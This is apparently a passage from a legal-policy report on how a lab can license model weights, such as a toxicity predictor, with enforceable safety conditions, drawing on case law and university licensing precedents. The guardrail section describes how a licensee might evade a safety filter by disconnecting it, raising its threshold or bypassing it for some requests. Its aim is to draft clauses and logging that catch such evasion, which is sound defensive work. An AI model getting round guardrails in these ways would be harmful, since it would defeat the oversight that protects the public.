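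Later writing mostly agrees with Henderson and Lemley. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) follows them but notes that there is no settled precedent. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that copyright excludes functional knowledge on purpose, to protect competition, so courts should not treat the exclusion as a gap to fill. In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. But the applicant there had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, so a court could still find enough human authorship in a carefully designed model.

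The closest ruling in a developer's favour comes from China and rests on unfair competition. Douyin, which runs the Chinese version of TikTok, sued Yiruike over a model that turns people into animated characters. According to the National Law Review, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two companies' models highly identical in architecture and in the data of some of their layers, and Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences. China Law & Practice's *First-Ever AI Parameters Ruling; New Pharma Strategy; and Market Access Restrictions Eased* (2025) calls the judgment, of 31 March 2025, the first in China to protect a model's structure and parameters in this way. China's Supreme People's Court later included the dispute among the typical cases it publishes to make lower courts more consistent (National Law Review, *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases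 of Unfair Competition in 2025*, 2025). The ruling helps a developer whose competitor copies its model, but gives little guidance on a customer who misuses a lawfully obtained copy.

Two better-known European cases concern whether weights contain copies of other people's works. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics. London's High Court held that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, and that case was on appeal in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). These cases do not give a lab copyright in its own weights, but they matter to a licensor because a lab whose weights contain someone else's text may need that person's permission before handing them over.

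The software that runs the model is a safer basis for a licence, since people wrote it. But Henderson and Lemley point out that this software is usually simple and interchangeable. A company that loses permission to use the lab's program can load the weights into another one.

### Trade secrets and patents

Trade secret law may suit the lab better than copyright for weights it has delivered. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, an owner can sue someone who received a secret under a duty to keep it confidential or limit its use, and then used it without consent. If the contract allows the drug company to use the weights only for testing medicines and the company uses them to design a poison, the lab can argue that the company misappropriated the secret. The lab may also have a claim against a partner who received the weights and had reason to know about the duty.

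To keep this claim, the contract has to designate the weights as confidential, name the people who may open the files and require proper security. A lab that hands out fifty copies without such terms may lose protection, as it would if it released the weights publicly. The claim also fails against a rival who independently trains a similar predictor or reverse-engineers the lab's predictor from a lawfully obtained product. Protection for the weights doesn't cover every output, so a list of toxic compounds that has left the company may need its own confidentiality clause.

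A patent is well suited to limiting use because its owner can stop others from using the invention, as well as from copying it. In *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), a manufacturer had permission to make patented amplifiers for home radios but knowingly sold some for use in cinemas. The US Supreme Court held that these sales infringed the patents. A lab with a patent on its predictor could similarly license it only for testing medicines.

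The patent is hard to get. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the federal appeals court for patents refused protection for applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data, in that case television schedules. A standard network trained on toxicity data would probably face the same objection, although a new training method might not. The patent office also normally publishes applications after 18 months, so the lab has to disclose the method. Even with a patent, the lab would have no claim against a competitor who gets the same predictions by a different method.

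### Condition or covenant

Even if a court accepts that the lab has copyright in the weights, or that the company is using the lab's own software, the lab still has to show that the broken term limits the company's permission to copy. If the term is only a promise (a covenant), the lab can sue for breach of contract but not for infringement.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned free software for controlling model railways. Robert Jacobsen's licence let anyone copy and change the files "provided that" they credited the authors and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without doing so. The trial judge treated the terms as mere promises, but the appeals court held that they were conditions, partly because "provided that" usually introduces a condition under California contract law, and partly because the terms governed how people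 could copy and modify the files. Jacobsen could set conditions even though he gave the software away.

In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a second appeals court held that breaking a license term, however it is worded, infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically while its owner was away. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned such programs in its terms of use and argued that players who used Glider lost their permission to run the game, so they infringed copyright whenever their computers copied it into memory. The court rejected this argument because the ban lacked that connection. It reasoned that software companies could otherwise turn any conduct they disliked into copyright infringement. The court explained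 that a player who altered the game without permission would infringe, but one who harassed other players would only break a promise.

"Do not design toxins" is closer to the ban on harassment. A chemist who designs a poison copies the weights into memory, but would make an identical copy when looking for a painkiller. Writing "on condition that" before the ban would not link the harmful purpose to the copying.

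The guardrail condition fits better. If the predictor and the guardrail form one program, disconnecting the guardrail may be an unauthorised adaptation. The lab can also permit copying the weights only onto machines where the guardrail is running. The duty to report incidents fits worst, because failing to report an incident doesn't involve copying anything.

A lab could try to solve the weapons problem by permitting copies of the weights only for registered medicine projects, so that any copy made for a weapons project falls outside the permission. This wording is worth including, but a judge who follows *MDY* may see it as the ban on toxins in another form. The ruling binds federal courts only in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, though courts elsewhere may follow it.

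Blizzard did win on another ground. Its software detected programs like Glider and blocked their users, and the court found that MDY had unlawfully sold a tool for getting round it. A lab that delivers a sealed, encrypted package might make a similar claim against someone who sells a tool for opening it, because the package contains copyrighted software. The claim would be much weaker for a guardrail attached to openly delivered weights. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Copyright Office took the position in 2024 that bypassing a model's guardrails is not circumvention in this sense. They also doubt that removing safeguards from weights someone lawfully holds counts as hacking under federal law.

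### When a contract resembles copyright too closely

If a copyright claim fails, the lab can still try to enforce the company's promises as a contract. But federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, some state-law claims that would create a private equivalent of copyright, and courts disagree about when contract claims fall into that category.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a licence that limited the use of a telephone directory on disc, although the listings had no copyright. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in a case that the lyrics website Genius brought against Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that its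 contract claim was in substance a copyright claim.

Henderson and Lemley think that bans on training competing models are the most likely to fail for this reason. Courts are more likely to enforce terms on responsible use, especially if the terms are specific and have little to do with copying. A court can readily see a ban on weapons work as a matter of public safety.

The lab does better under *MDY* if a condition is about copying, but better under the preemption rules if it is about something else. The lab can therefore write each important condition twice, once as a limit on permission to copy and once as a separate promise about conduct, so that if a court rejects one, the other may stand.

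A negotiated contract is also much safer from copyright preemption than terms posted on a website. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge held that copyright law overrode a social network's contract claims against a company that collected its public posts. But he distinguished the network's mass terms from an "arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". A signed agreement between a lab and a drug company, each with its own lawyer, is closer to the kind his ruling didn't override. A promise to pay also makes preemption less likely in many courts. The agreement can require disputes to be heard in a federal court in Chicago rather than New York, if the Chicago court would have jurisdiction.

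*Shadow Derivatives* recommends that courts look more closely at contracts that give AI vendors exclusive control over what their systems learn from customers. The lab can avoid that controversy by keeping the safety conditions separate from any clause in which it claims the company's data or bars the company from competing. If a judge strikes out the commercial clause, a severability clause should keep the rest of the contract in force, including the safety conditions.

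### Whom the contract binds

The company that signs the license may not be the company that runs the model. A drug group might have its American parent sign while a subsidiary in Singapore owns the computers. The lab should have both sign, or make the parent responsible for every subsidiary that gets access and require each subsidiary to accept the conditions in writing.

Outside the group, a ban on passing on the weights without the lab's consent is the simplest protection. If the company needs an outside laboratory to run the predictor, the lab can agree to that transfer with a flow-down clause:

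> The Company must not give the Weights to another person unless that person first signs the safety conditions in Schedule A and agrees that the Lab may enforce them directly. The Company is liable to the Lab for any breach by that person. No recipient may pass on the Weights.

Without the right to enforce the conditions directly, the lab would have to persuade the drug company to act against its partner. The company's own liability gives it a reason to choose partners carefully.

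California has written a similar duty into law. Its AI Transparency Act, as Henderson and Lemley describe it, requires certain providers to include a hidden mark in AI-generated content and to bind their licensees by contract to keep the marking function. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled the function must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A lab could set the same deadline for revoking the licence of a customer that disconnects a guardrail, which would give its managers less room to delay when the customer is valuable.

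If the outside laboratory passes the weights to someone who has not signed an agreement, the lab may still have a trade secret claim, provided that person knew or should have known where the weights came from. The origin can be hard to prove because people sometimes alter a model slightly before redistributing it against its licence, according to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025). Meta sent copyright takedown notices after unofficial copies of its first Llama model appeared online, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

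It may also have become harder to sue people who merely help others infringe copyright. Copyhype (2026), a copyright-law blog, reports that the US Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* has substantially changed this area of law. The lab should not count on being able to sue a website over copies its users exchange.

### What a court can order

Damages for breach of contract put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the drug company disconnects the guardrail for a month and nobody is hurt, the lab has probably lost only what it spent finding out. If someone uses the predictor to poison a hundred people, the victims suffer the main loss. They may be able to sue the company, but the lab can't claim compensation for their injuries, and its own losses, such as damage to its reputation, are difficult to prove. Damages are also a poor substitute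 for preventing the poisoning, which is what the lab wants.

An indemnity helps with part of the problem by requiring the company to repay the lab for legal costs and damages if victims sue the lab because of the company's breach. The contract could also let victims enforce the safety conditions themselves, but a drug company will be reluctant to accept claims from an unlimited number of strangers.

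Copyright offers better monetary remedies if the lab can show infringement. An American court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, even if the lab doesn't prove any loss, and may order the infringer to pay the lab's legal fees. To qualify for these remedies, the lab generally has to register the work before the infringement begins, so it should register at least its software before delivery.

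The lab usually wants an injunction, a court order to stop using the model or switch the guardrail back on. Courts do not grant these orders automatically. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that a patent owner that had won its infringement claim against eBay still had to show four things to get a permanent injunction: that it had suffered irreparable injury, that money would not adequately compensate it, that an injunction was fair given the hardship to each side, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

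The Court also rejected the idea that a patent owner who only licenses can never get an injunction. It noted that university researchers, for example, may reasonably prefer to license an invention rather than commercialise it themselves, and a nonprofit lab is in much the same position. But the lab would still need evidence of irreparable harm. Jacobsen won his appeal but again failed to get a preliminary injunction because he had not shown that such harm was likely.

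The lab can prepare that evidence in the contract by having the company acknowledge that running the predictor without a guardrail may endanger people in ways money can't repair, and that the lab exists to prevent such harm. A court may disregard the statement, but the company will find it harder to argue later that the condition was a technicality.

If a contract fixes the sum owed for a breach, known as liquidated damages, the lab doesn't have to prove its loss. American courts enforce the sum if it is reasonable given the expected or actual harm and the difficulty of proving it, but they don't enforce a penalty. If the lab expects each guardrail breach to cost it C$120,000 for outside investigators, C$50,000 in staff time and C$30,000 for retesting, it can defend a sum of C$200,000. A sum of C$50 million, set because the predictor might one day help a poisoner, would look like a penalty.

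Terminating the license is cheaper than suing, since the lab can send a notice without asking a judge. The company then has no permission to run the model, so the lab has a simpler case if the company keeps running it. But if the lab has already delivered the weights, the notice doesn't technically prevent the company from using them.

### Drafting the three conditions

A good condition lets an outsider tell from records whether the company has complied. The examples below show possible wordings, which a lawyer would have to adapt to the contract and the governing law.

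#### The guardrail

"The company keeps the guardrail switched on" leaves too much room for evasion. The company could leave the guardrail running but raise the blocking threshold so high that it never blocks anything, or send only some requests through it. A clearer version would be:

> The Company may copy the Weights into a computer's memory only while an Approved Guardrail checks every request before the Predictor receives it and every answer before the user receives it. An Approved Guardrail is a version listed in Schedule B, with the file fingerprint and blocking threshold shown there. As a separate obligation, the Company promises not to run the Predictor in any other way.

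A file fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The first sentence ties the condition to copying, and the last makes the condition a promise the lab can enforce even if copyright doesn't protect the weights.

To provide evidence, the predictor and the guardrail should each log a serial number and time for every request. If the predictor logged 1,040,000 answers and the guardrail logged only 1,000,000 completed checks, the company has to explain the extra 40,000 answers. Neither log needs to name a compound, so the lab can check the totals without learning which medicines the company is developing.

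The clause also needs an exception for good-faith testing. Henderson and Lemley criticise Meta's Llama 3.2 terms for banning any circumvention of safety measures without protecting good-faith researchers. The company's security staff should be free to attack the guardrail on an isolated machine if they tell the lab beforehand and share the weaknesses they find.

#### Weapons work

"No work on pathogens or toxins as weapons" expresses the right aim but depends on what someone intended. The draft keeps that ban and adds acts that an auditor can recognise:

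> The Company must not use the Predictor or its answers to help anyone develop or produce a weapon prohibited by the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological Weapons Convention. Without the Lab's written approval of a named project, the Company must not submit a chemical listed in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, or run an automated search that favours higher predicted toxicity to humans. Each request must carry the number of a project in the Company's register, with its purpose and the scientist in charge.

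A list alone would miss new poisons and would also catch some legitimate work. Schedule 1 includes a nitrogen mustard that doctors use against a type of lymphoma, and many cancer drugs are deliberately toxic to human cells. The lab should therefore promise to answer a request for approval within ten working days.

The project register makes a breach easier to prove. The lab may never learn why a chemist ran a search for highly toxic compounds, but it can show that nobody registered a project for it. Failing to keep the register is itself a breach, so a company can't avoid a breach by keeping no records. A dishonest employee could still invent a project, but if an auditor selected it, the scientist in charge would have to support it with other documents.

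#### Incident reports

A duty to report "any incident within 72 hours" leaves two things open: what counts as an incident, and when the 72 hours begin. Lawyers could spend three weeks confirming that weights had leaked and then claim that the company had only just found out. The revised condition covers suspicion:

> The Company must notify the Lab within 72 hours after any employee or contractor first has reasonable grounds to suspect an Incident. An Incident is any unauthorised access to the Weights, any answer given without an Approved Guardrail, any breach of the weapons condition, or any death or serious injury to which an answer may have contributed. The first notice need only contain the facts known at the time. The Company must follow it with a full report within 14 days.

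European data protection law similarly requires a company, in normal cases, to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach. The lab's notice period starts earlier, at reasonable suspicion, so the evidence includes help-desk messages and security alerts as well as the final report.

The company needs a reason to report its own failures. The lab could waive the C$200,000 for an accidental guardrail failure if the company reports it on time, but charge the full sum if an auditor finds it first. It could also promise to keep reports confidential unless the law or an immediate danger to the public requires disclosure.

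#### Checking, repairing and ending

The conditions need different enforcement terms because a 30-day period to remedy a breach can work for a software fault, but not for a weapons project, which the company cannot undo.

| Term | Guardrail | No weapons work | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit right | An independent auditor may inspect logs and software twice a year on ten days' notice, or within 48 hours after a discrepancy. | An independent chemist, bound to secrecy, may compare a sample of requests with the project register. | The auditor may inspect security alerts and incident records. |
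| Cure period | The company has 24 hours to repair an accidental fault, with the predictor stopped. It has none after deliberate removal. | The company has five working days to supply a missing record. It has none for prohibited work. | The company may correct details within 14 days, but it cannot cure a late first notice. |
| Suspension | Permission to run the predictor stops when the guardrail stops. | The lab may suspend use on reasonable suspicion while an independent expert decides within 14 days. | The lab may suspend use until the company sends a notice it has wrongly withheld. |
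| After termination | The company deletes every copy, an officer certifies the deletion, and the company keeps the logs for two years. | The ban continues for answers the company has already received. | The duty continues for incidents discovered within five years, and for any later leak of the weights. |

A suspension notice can help the lab even though the company still holds the weights. The lab may find it hard to prove that a suspicious search was for a weapon, but it can easily prove that the predictor ran on Tuesday after a valid notice on Monday. The expert's decision protects the company from losing months of research to a mistaken suspicion.

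The contract should list the provisions that survive termination. Otherwise the company may argue that its duties ended when its license did, just when the lab needs to check that the company has deleted the weights. The contract should also let the lab recover its legal fees if it wins in court, because American courts usually make each side pay its own lawyers, and a nonprofit can run out of money before a drug company does.

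### Canada and the European Union

Labs outside the United States face many of the same doubts about copyright. Henderson and Lemley cite Sancho McCann on similar problems with weights in Canadian law, and Begoña Gonzalez Otero on those problems in the EU. Trade secret law is more promising. An EU directive makes it unlawful to use a trade secret in breach of a contractual duty to limit its use. Using the predictor for weapons fits that description well. In Canada, a person who receives information in confidence can be liable for using it for another purpose.

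The preemption problem is smaller in Canada and the EU. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court held that if the EU's database rules do not protect a database, they do not stop its owner from restricting its use by contract. Canada's Copyright Act has no direct counterpart to the American preemption section, and it expressly preserves claims for breach of confidence. A lab in Montreal or Paris could therefore benefit from choosing local law to govern its license, provided a local judgment could be enforced where the licensee keeps its machines and money.

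Courts in Canada's common-law provinces readily issue injunctions to enforce an express promise not to do something, so "must not run the Predictor without an Approved Guardrail" is better wording than "must maintain safeguards". These courts are more hesitant than American courts to let someone who isn't party to a contract enforce it, so the lab should have each recipient sign a contract directly with the lab.

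Quebec, where LawZero is based, governs contracts under a civil code rather than common law. A creditor there can collect an agreed penalty without proving loss, though a court may reduce an abusive one. France has a similar rule for manifestly excessive penalties. In both places, the lab could set a penalty somewhat above its expected costs with less risk of losing the whole clause.

### Will strict terms drive licensees away?

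The drug company may object to these conditions and choose another model, since some rivals ask for much less. Alibaba's Qwen models, for instance, mostly come under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and their descriptions on model-sharing sites do not mention Qwen's usage policy, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. If the company moves to an unrestricted model of the same quality, the lab loses the income and its safety conditions no longer protect the public.

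This objection is strong for a general language model, which a customer can easily replace, but weaker for a specialised predictor that outperforms anything the customer can download. *Shadow Derivatives* reports that even large customers usually accept AI vendors' standard restrictions on use and negotiate mainly over price and service. But those vendors have more bargaining power than a small lab, so their experience shows only that companies will accept strict terms for a product they badly want.

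Some conditions also burden the company more than others. An honest drug company loses almost nothing by promising not to make weapons. But the guardrail delays its work whenever it blocks a harmless request, and an audit may expose its most valuable research. So the lab can compromise on the parts that burden honest customers, for example by accepting an auditor the company trusts, keeping compound names out of the logs and responding quickly when the guardrail blocks something by mistake. Precise wording helps too, since the company's lawyers can estimate the cost of 48 hours' notice and a C$200,000 sum much more easily than the cost of "appropriate safeguards".

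A company that accepts the terms may well keep even those a court might not enforce. Henderson and Lemley note that corporate users may comply to avoid a long lawsuit, and cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan that people feel they should honour contracts even when they are not legally required to. If a drug company accepts the price, the guardrail and the audits but refuses to sign the ban on weapons work, the lab has reason to worry about weapons use before it delivers the weights.

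## Running a licensing programme as universities do

A lab can spend months negotiating terms with a single drug company, but with thirty applicants it needs a routine for deciding who gets the model, for what purpose and at what price. Universities have had such a routine for decades. Most large research universities run a technology transfer office, which licenses discoveries to companies because the university doesn't want to make and sell products itself. These offices designed their procedure to get neglected inventions into use, but a safety-minded lab also wants to keep its model away from some users.

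### From disclosure to licence

The procedure starts with an invention disclosure, a form on which researchers tell the office what they made, who contributed and who paid for the work. The office then checks whether the university owns the result. Stanford University claims software whose authors made more than incidental use of university facilities or significant use of university resources, or wrote it under an outside sponsor's contract or grant.

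Next, the office assesses whether the invention works outside the laboratory, whether a company would pay for it and whether the law can protect it. If it looks promising, the office usually applies for a patent, though it may rely on copyright for software. Patents are expensive, so offices like to find a licensee that will cover the cost.

Finding any licensee can be hard. Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing offered existing companies the search technology that Larry Page and Sergey Brin had developed as graduate students, and they all turned it down. According to the office's fiftieth-anniversary report, one company called back to ask for a non-exclusive licence just as Page and Brin were preparing to start their own business. The licensing officer, Luis Mejia, refused because he thought it would hurt the students' chances. A lab's licensing staff would need the same freedom to turn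 away paying customers, though more often because they distrusted the customer.

Mejia's decision also shows why the choice between exclusive and non-exclusive licences matters. With an exclusive licence, the university promises not to license anyone else for the same purpose. A company that has to spend ten years testing a drug may not begin without that promise, since a rival could sell the same drug. A laboratory method that hundreds of companies can use at once needs no such protection. The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, considers whether exclusivity is justified in each case and tries to limit its scope, according to its *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations*.

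The lab can limit it by defining a field of use, meaning the applications the licence covers. Tulane University (2025) offers start-ups exclusive worldwide rights to software and algorithms, but only for the fields in an agreed business plan. If an invention has many applications, the university and the start-up discuss which ones to include. The lab in the running example could license its predictor to the drug company for testing medicines and to another company for testing pesticides, and neither licence would permit work on weapons.

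An exclusive licensee might also license an invention just to keep it from competitors. Universities guard against this with development milestones, such as a working prototype within two years. The Harvard Office of Technology Development's *Sample Basic Patent Rights Exclusive License Agreement* has one attachment for the milestones and another for the licensee's development plan. A university official interviewed for *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, said that the university rarely has to remind licensees of their milestones but terminates the licence if a company can't bring the invention to market. The university may then license the invention to another company.

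The licensee pays in cash, shares or both. Cash payments can include a royalty, which usually rises with sales. Tulane charges software start-ups nothing at signing. Each start-up chooses either to give the university 2.5 per cent of the company or to pay a 2.5 per cent success fee, usually due when the company is sold or goes public. If a start-up sold for $40 million, either choice might bring the university about $1 million.

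Finally, the university reserves rights for research. Stanford's licence to Google let the university keep using the search technology in its own work, including sponsored research and collaborations, and publish information about it. These rights are essential for an AI lab. Without them, a lab that gave a company exclusive control of its predictor could need the company's permission to study the predictor's failures.

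### The Bayh-Dole Act and a right no agency has used

Much of this procedure in the United States rests on the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. Before then, the federal government often kept the patents on inventions it had paid for, and companies made little use of them. The Act lets universities and other recipients of federal money keep and license these patents.

In return, recipients have to meet several deadlines. According to National Law Review's *Government-Funded Inventions and iEdison*, a recipient must report an invention to the funding agency within two months of the inventor's written disclosure. It then normally has two years to decide whether to keep the rights, and one more to apply for a patent. The Act covers an invention if someone conceived it or first made it work under a federal grant, so an idea from before the grant can count.

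The government also keeps a power known as the march-in right, which lets the agency that funded an invention require its owner or exclusive licensee to license it to someone else. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. It needs one of four grounds:

- The owner isn't taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use.
- The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
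- They are not meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations.
- An exclusive licensee has broken the rule on manufacturing in the United States, or the owner never obtained the required promise to manufacture there.

No agency has ever exercised this right, according to a February 2026 GAO report. Agencies had received about a dozen petitions, mostly about the price of drugs and other medical products, and declined them all. Several petitions concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost uninsured patients as much as $178,000 a year and relied on patents from federally funded work at the University of California. The Department of Health and Human Services refused in 2023 because the drug was widely available. It also doubted that the slow procedure would lower the price much before the patents expired.

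Later that year, a federal standards agency published draft guidance that would let agencies consider price. GAO found that, as of December 2025, the agency had no timetable for finishing it. Universities submitted 52 comments, all opposing the draft, and many warned that companies and investors would avoid federally funded inventions if the government might intervene later. A lab that insists on strong safety conditions can expect the same argument from investors. But GAO found no evidence of how using the march-in right would affect licensing, because nobody has used it.

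The latest threat came in August 2025, when the Department of Commerce wrote to Harvard saying it intended to begin the march-in process. It accused the university of missing deadlines, neglecting American manufacturers and failing to put inventions to use. AIP reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had written on X that if Harvard wouldn't honour the Act, "we will find someone who will". *March-In Rights Revisited*, a note by the law firm Quarles, points out that only the agency that funded an invention can start the process, and that none appeared to have done so. The firm also suspected the letter might be more political than substantive.

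Even if an agency used the march-in right, it would do little for safety. The right is meant for inventions that are neglected or in short supply, and it only lets the agency grant more licences. If the drug company in the example misused a patented, federally funded predictor, the agency could license a second company to use it but could not revoke the first company's licence.

The Act's reporting duties have had a clearer effect. National Law Review's *iEdison* describes a public case in which a contractor assigned its patent to the government after failing to comply with them, but adds that agencies usually accept late corrections. An official can see from a database that a report is missing, but needs a long investigation to decide whether a company offers a drug on reasonable terms.

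Bayh-Dole doesn't apply to Canadian or German money, so LawZero's new funders would have to put any similar right into their own agreements with the lab.

### Most inventions earn little

AUTM, the American association of technology transfer professionals, surveys universities every year. Its *Driving the Innovation Economy* (2026), which draws on the 2024 survey, counts more than 580,000 invention disclosures, 149,000 US patents and 19,000 start-ups since 1996. That is about one patent for every four disclosures, though a single invention can lead to several patents. AUTM also says that 69 per cent of university licences go to start-ups and small companies. That share may rest on older data, because figures on licences to start-ups are missing for 2022 to 2024, according to NCSES, the US government's science statistics centre.

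These totals do not measure profit. Walter Valdivia of the Brookings Institution estimated in 2013 that, on average over the previous two decades, more than four in five university offices had failed to cover their costs. His estimate is old and leaves out benefits such as research contracts and useful products, but it is still a reason for a lab not to count on licence fees to pay its researchers.

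Even Stanford, one of the most successful universities at licensing, has earned most of its licensing income from a few inventions. Stanford OTL's *OTL overview* reports that the university earned about $1.7 billion from licensing between 1970 and 2014. Three of its roughly 10,000 inventions brought in about 64 per cent of that: a type of antibody technology ($486 million), Google ($340 million) and a method for recombining DNA ($255 million). Only 77 inventions had earned more than $1 million each.

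The Google money came almost entirely from shares. Stanford received 1.8 million shares for the search licence and sold them for $336 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stanford Reaps Windfall From Google Stock Sale* (2005). It sold about a tenth for $15.7 million when Google went public in August 2004 and the rest early in 2005, according to redOrbit's *Stanford Earns $336 Million Off Google Stock*. By 2014, shares in all other companies had earned Stanford only $57 million, compared with $1.28 billion from cash royalties. A lab that accepted shares instead of fees from each licensee would probably have a portfolio like Stanford's without the Google shares.

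Licensing still brings Stanford a steady income, which came to more than $88 million from 1,014 technologies in the 2025 financial year, according to the university's *Technology & Inventions*. But a nonprofit lab with three or four models cannot spread its risk over that many inventions.

### What Stanford could not tell Google to do

The terms of the search licence are public because Google filed them with the American stock market regulator. Stanford first licensed the technology to Google in 1998, and they replaced that contract with the *Google and Stanford Amended and Restated License Agreement* (2003). The 2003 agreement gave Google exclusive rights for internet search until September 2011 and non-exclusive rights after that.

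Stanford's licence required Google to report on its progress each year. Stanford could make the licence non-exclusive if Google missed certain development conditions, and could end it if Google failed to remedy a breach within 30 days of written notice. Even after termination, Google could have kept using the software internally to serve its existing sublicensees.

The published terms of Stanford's licence to Google don't restrict what Google could do with search, except that it had to obey US export laws. In January 2006, Google launched a search service in China that left out results the government objected to. This was still internet search, so Stanford had no obvious contractual ground for complaint. Stanford had even less control over Google's email and advertising businesses, because the licence covered a technology rather than the company's conduct in general. The published copy omits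 some passages, which could include a restriction, but most of the gaps are in clauses on money, warranties, insurance and patent lawsuits.

The licence would also have survived a sale of Google. Google normally needed Stanford's permission to transfer it, but only had to notify the university if another company bought a controlling share. Stanford's shares in Google didn't give the university control either. They were a small minority stake, and Stanford lost the votes that came with them when it sold them.

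This may have been a reasonable bargain for a method of ranking web pages, since Stanford's stated aim was to get the technology to the public as early as possible. A lab with a dangerous model would need to add conditions on use, and some university licences include such conditions.

### Licences with ethical conditions

#### The Broad Institute and gene editing

The best-known ethical conditions concern CRISPR, a method of changing DNA at a chosen place. The Broad Institute, which holds important patents on CRISPR, granted its first licence for agricultural use in 2016 to Monsanto, then one of the world's largest seed companies. The licence was non-exclusive, and neither side disclosed its price, according to The Scientist's *Monsanto Buys Rights to CRISPR*.

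The licence barred gene drives, which make nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit a chosen gene, so the gene can spread through a whole population within a few generations. Scientific American reported concern that this could harm ecosystems in unknown ways. The licence also barred Monsanto from using the technology to modify tobacco for sale or to make sterile seeds, which force farmers to buy new seeds every year.

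These bans are much narrower than "no unethical use". Broad Institute's *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture* explains that scientists use tobacco plants in basic research and to make therapeutic proteins, so the institute did not want to stop all work on them. Its ban on sterile seeds also exempts plants that are naturally sterile. The institute consulted outside experts before settling the list of bans. A lab could draft its weapons condition the same way, starting with the harm it wants to prevent and then asking chemists which legitimate work the wording would prohibit.

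The institute applied a similar policy in medicine. Its licence to Editas Medicine, a gene-editing company, barred changes to human embryos and to the cells that produce eggs and sperm, according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site. BioEdge also reported that academics had proposed in *Nature Biotechnology* that patent owners use such terms to supplement legislation.

The Broad Institute could enforce its bans by ending the licence and, since the licence did not cover the forbidden uses, by suing for patent infringement. Farmers and environmental groups had no contract with Monsanto, so they could not normally enforce the bans. No breach or lawsuit over the conditions seems to have become public. That may mean licensees obeyed, but it is weak evidence that the bans changed anyone's behaviour. Monsanto had already promised in 1999 not to sell seeds with sterility technology, so it probably lost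 little by giving up that use.

Patent conditions are also easy to avoid if someone else can license the same method without them. The Broad Institute and DuPont Pioneer, another seed company, each controlled patents that a plant breeder might need, and they agreed to offer non-exclusive licences to both sets together. Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* says that the joint licence kept the bans on gene drives, sterile seeds and tobacco products for people. This removed one way of avoiding the conditions. Labs that make similar guardrails or predictors could also agree on common safety terms, although they would need advice on competition law.

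A licence can do little about someone who never asks for one. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from human embryos he had edited. The ban in the Editas licence did not bind him, but a Chinese court later sent him to prison for illegal medical practice under public law, which applied whether or not he had signed a licence.

#### The Nine Points

In 2007 a group of American research institutions, including Stanford, Harvard and MIT, published nine principles for university licensing, known as the Nine Points. The group advised universities to reserve research rights for themselves and other nonprofits, to structure exclusive licences so that companies actually develop inventions, and to share research tools widely. The last point is that universities should consider terms that help neglected patients and poorer countries.

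The Nine Points statement is mostly about access. It tells universities to mind export controls but doesn't propose a list of forbidden uses. It is also voluntary, so nobody can sue a university for ignoring it. A principle becomes enforceable only when a university writes it into a licence, and then normally only the university can enforce it. A licensing officer can use the statement to resist an impatient company by showing that other universities ask for the same terms.

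#### Oxford's vaccine

The University of Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine licence shows how much can depend on a definition. In 2020 Oxford gave the drug company AstraZeneca exclusive rights to the vaccine. AstraZeneca promised to supply it without profit during the pandemic, and to continue doing so for poorer countries afterwards.

But AstraZeneca had a say in when the pandemic was over. The Financial Times reported in October 2020 that a memorandum between the company and a Brazilian manufacturer set the end at 1 July 2021, unless AstraZeneca, acting in good faith, considered that the pandemic was continuing. In November 2021 the company announced that it would begin to take a modest profit on new orders, although the World Health Organization did not end its global health emergency until May 2023.

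Oxford could enforce the terms of its licence, and a government could enforce the price in its own supply contract, but patients could enforce neither. The European Commission sued AstraZeneca in 2021 over late deliveries, but nobody appears to have sued over the end of the no-profit period. Wording like that in the Brazilian memorandum would have required a challenger to show that the company had acted in bad faith when judging whether the pandemic was over, which is much harder than pointing to a date or an announcement by the World Health Organization.

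The drug company in the example might similarly agree to keep the guardrail on "until it is no longer necessary". If the company decides when that is, the condition lasts only as long as the company wants it to. The contract should instead keep the guardrail on until the lab, or a named outside expert, agrees in writing that the company can remove it.

### What carries over to an AI model

Much of the university procedure assumes that an invention is slow to develop and stays valuable for years. A 20-year patent suits such an invention, but patents are slow to obtain. Stanford's search patent, filed in January 1998, was issued in September 2001. An AI lab might replace its predictor several times in that time.

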